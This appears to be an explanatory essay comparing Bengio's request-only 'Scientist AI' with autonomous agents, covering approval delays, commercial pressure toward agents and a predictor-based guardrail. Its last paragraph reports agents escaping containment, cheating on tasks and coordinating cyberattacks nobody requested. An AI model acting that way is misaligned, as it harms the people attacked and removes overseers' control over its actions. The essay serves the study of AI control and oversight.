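Waiting for people slows a request-only system most when its experiments are quick. A programming agent that runs 1,000 tests of one second each finishes in 17 minutes. If a person took a minute to approve and start each test, the same work would take about 17 hours. Two days of review before a twelve-week drug trial would add only about 2% to its length.

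*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a similar divide between fields. In mathematics and the search for better programs, where checking a solution takes almost no effort, systems that generate and score huge numbers of solutions have improved results on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, where tests are slow, Zitnik proposes leaving the choice of experiments to scientists, so a request channel would fit that field fairly well.

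It is less certain how much very capable systems would lose. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models experiments as taking the same time however intelligent the system is. If that is right, laboratory time would slow an agent with its own robots almost as much as a system that has to ask. But the paper acknowledges that a superintelligent system might invent tests of several theories at once, find cheaper substitutes, or replace some experiments with theory. A request-only system could suggest the same improvements, but it would have to wait for people to build and try each one.

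The Scientist AI might also lack practical skill. Bengio answers that a predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. That seems reasonable, but some of the system's knowledge would then come from agents that were free to act. Bengio also thinks that better reasoning could make the Scientist AI more capable than current models, but nobody can test this until someone trains a large one.

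Developers have had strong reasons to build agents instead. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, says in his summary that the main practical objection to the Scientist AI is that "the world wants agents". An assistant that books the clinic is worth more to most customers than one that asks them to book it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argues that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that act on their own. A company that held back while its rivals did not could fall behind and lose any influence over how safely the others proceed. Bengio thinks the leading companies could afford to try his design but are too absorbed in small improvements to their current methods to give it attention.

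Agents carry risks of their own. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated cyberattacks that nobody asked for. A system that really could only send requests would have had to persuade people to carry out those attacks. Even so, LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for agents, not a replacement for them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Bengio agreed with Wiblin's rough estimate that adding a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the computing cost. Developers may find that easier to accept than giving up agents.
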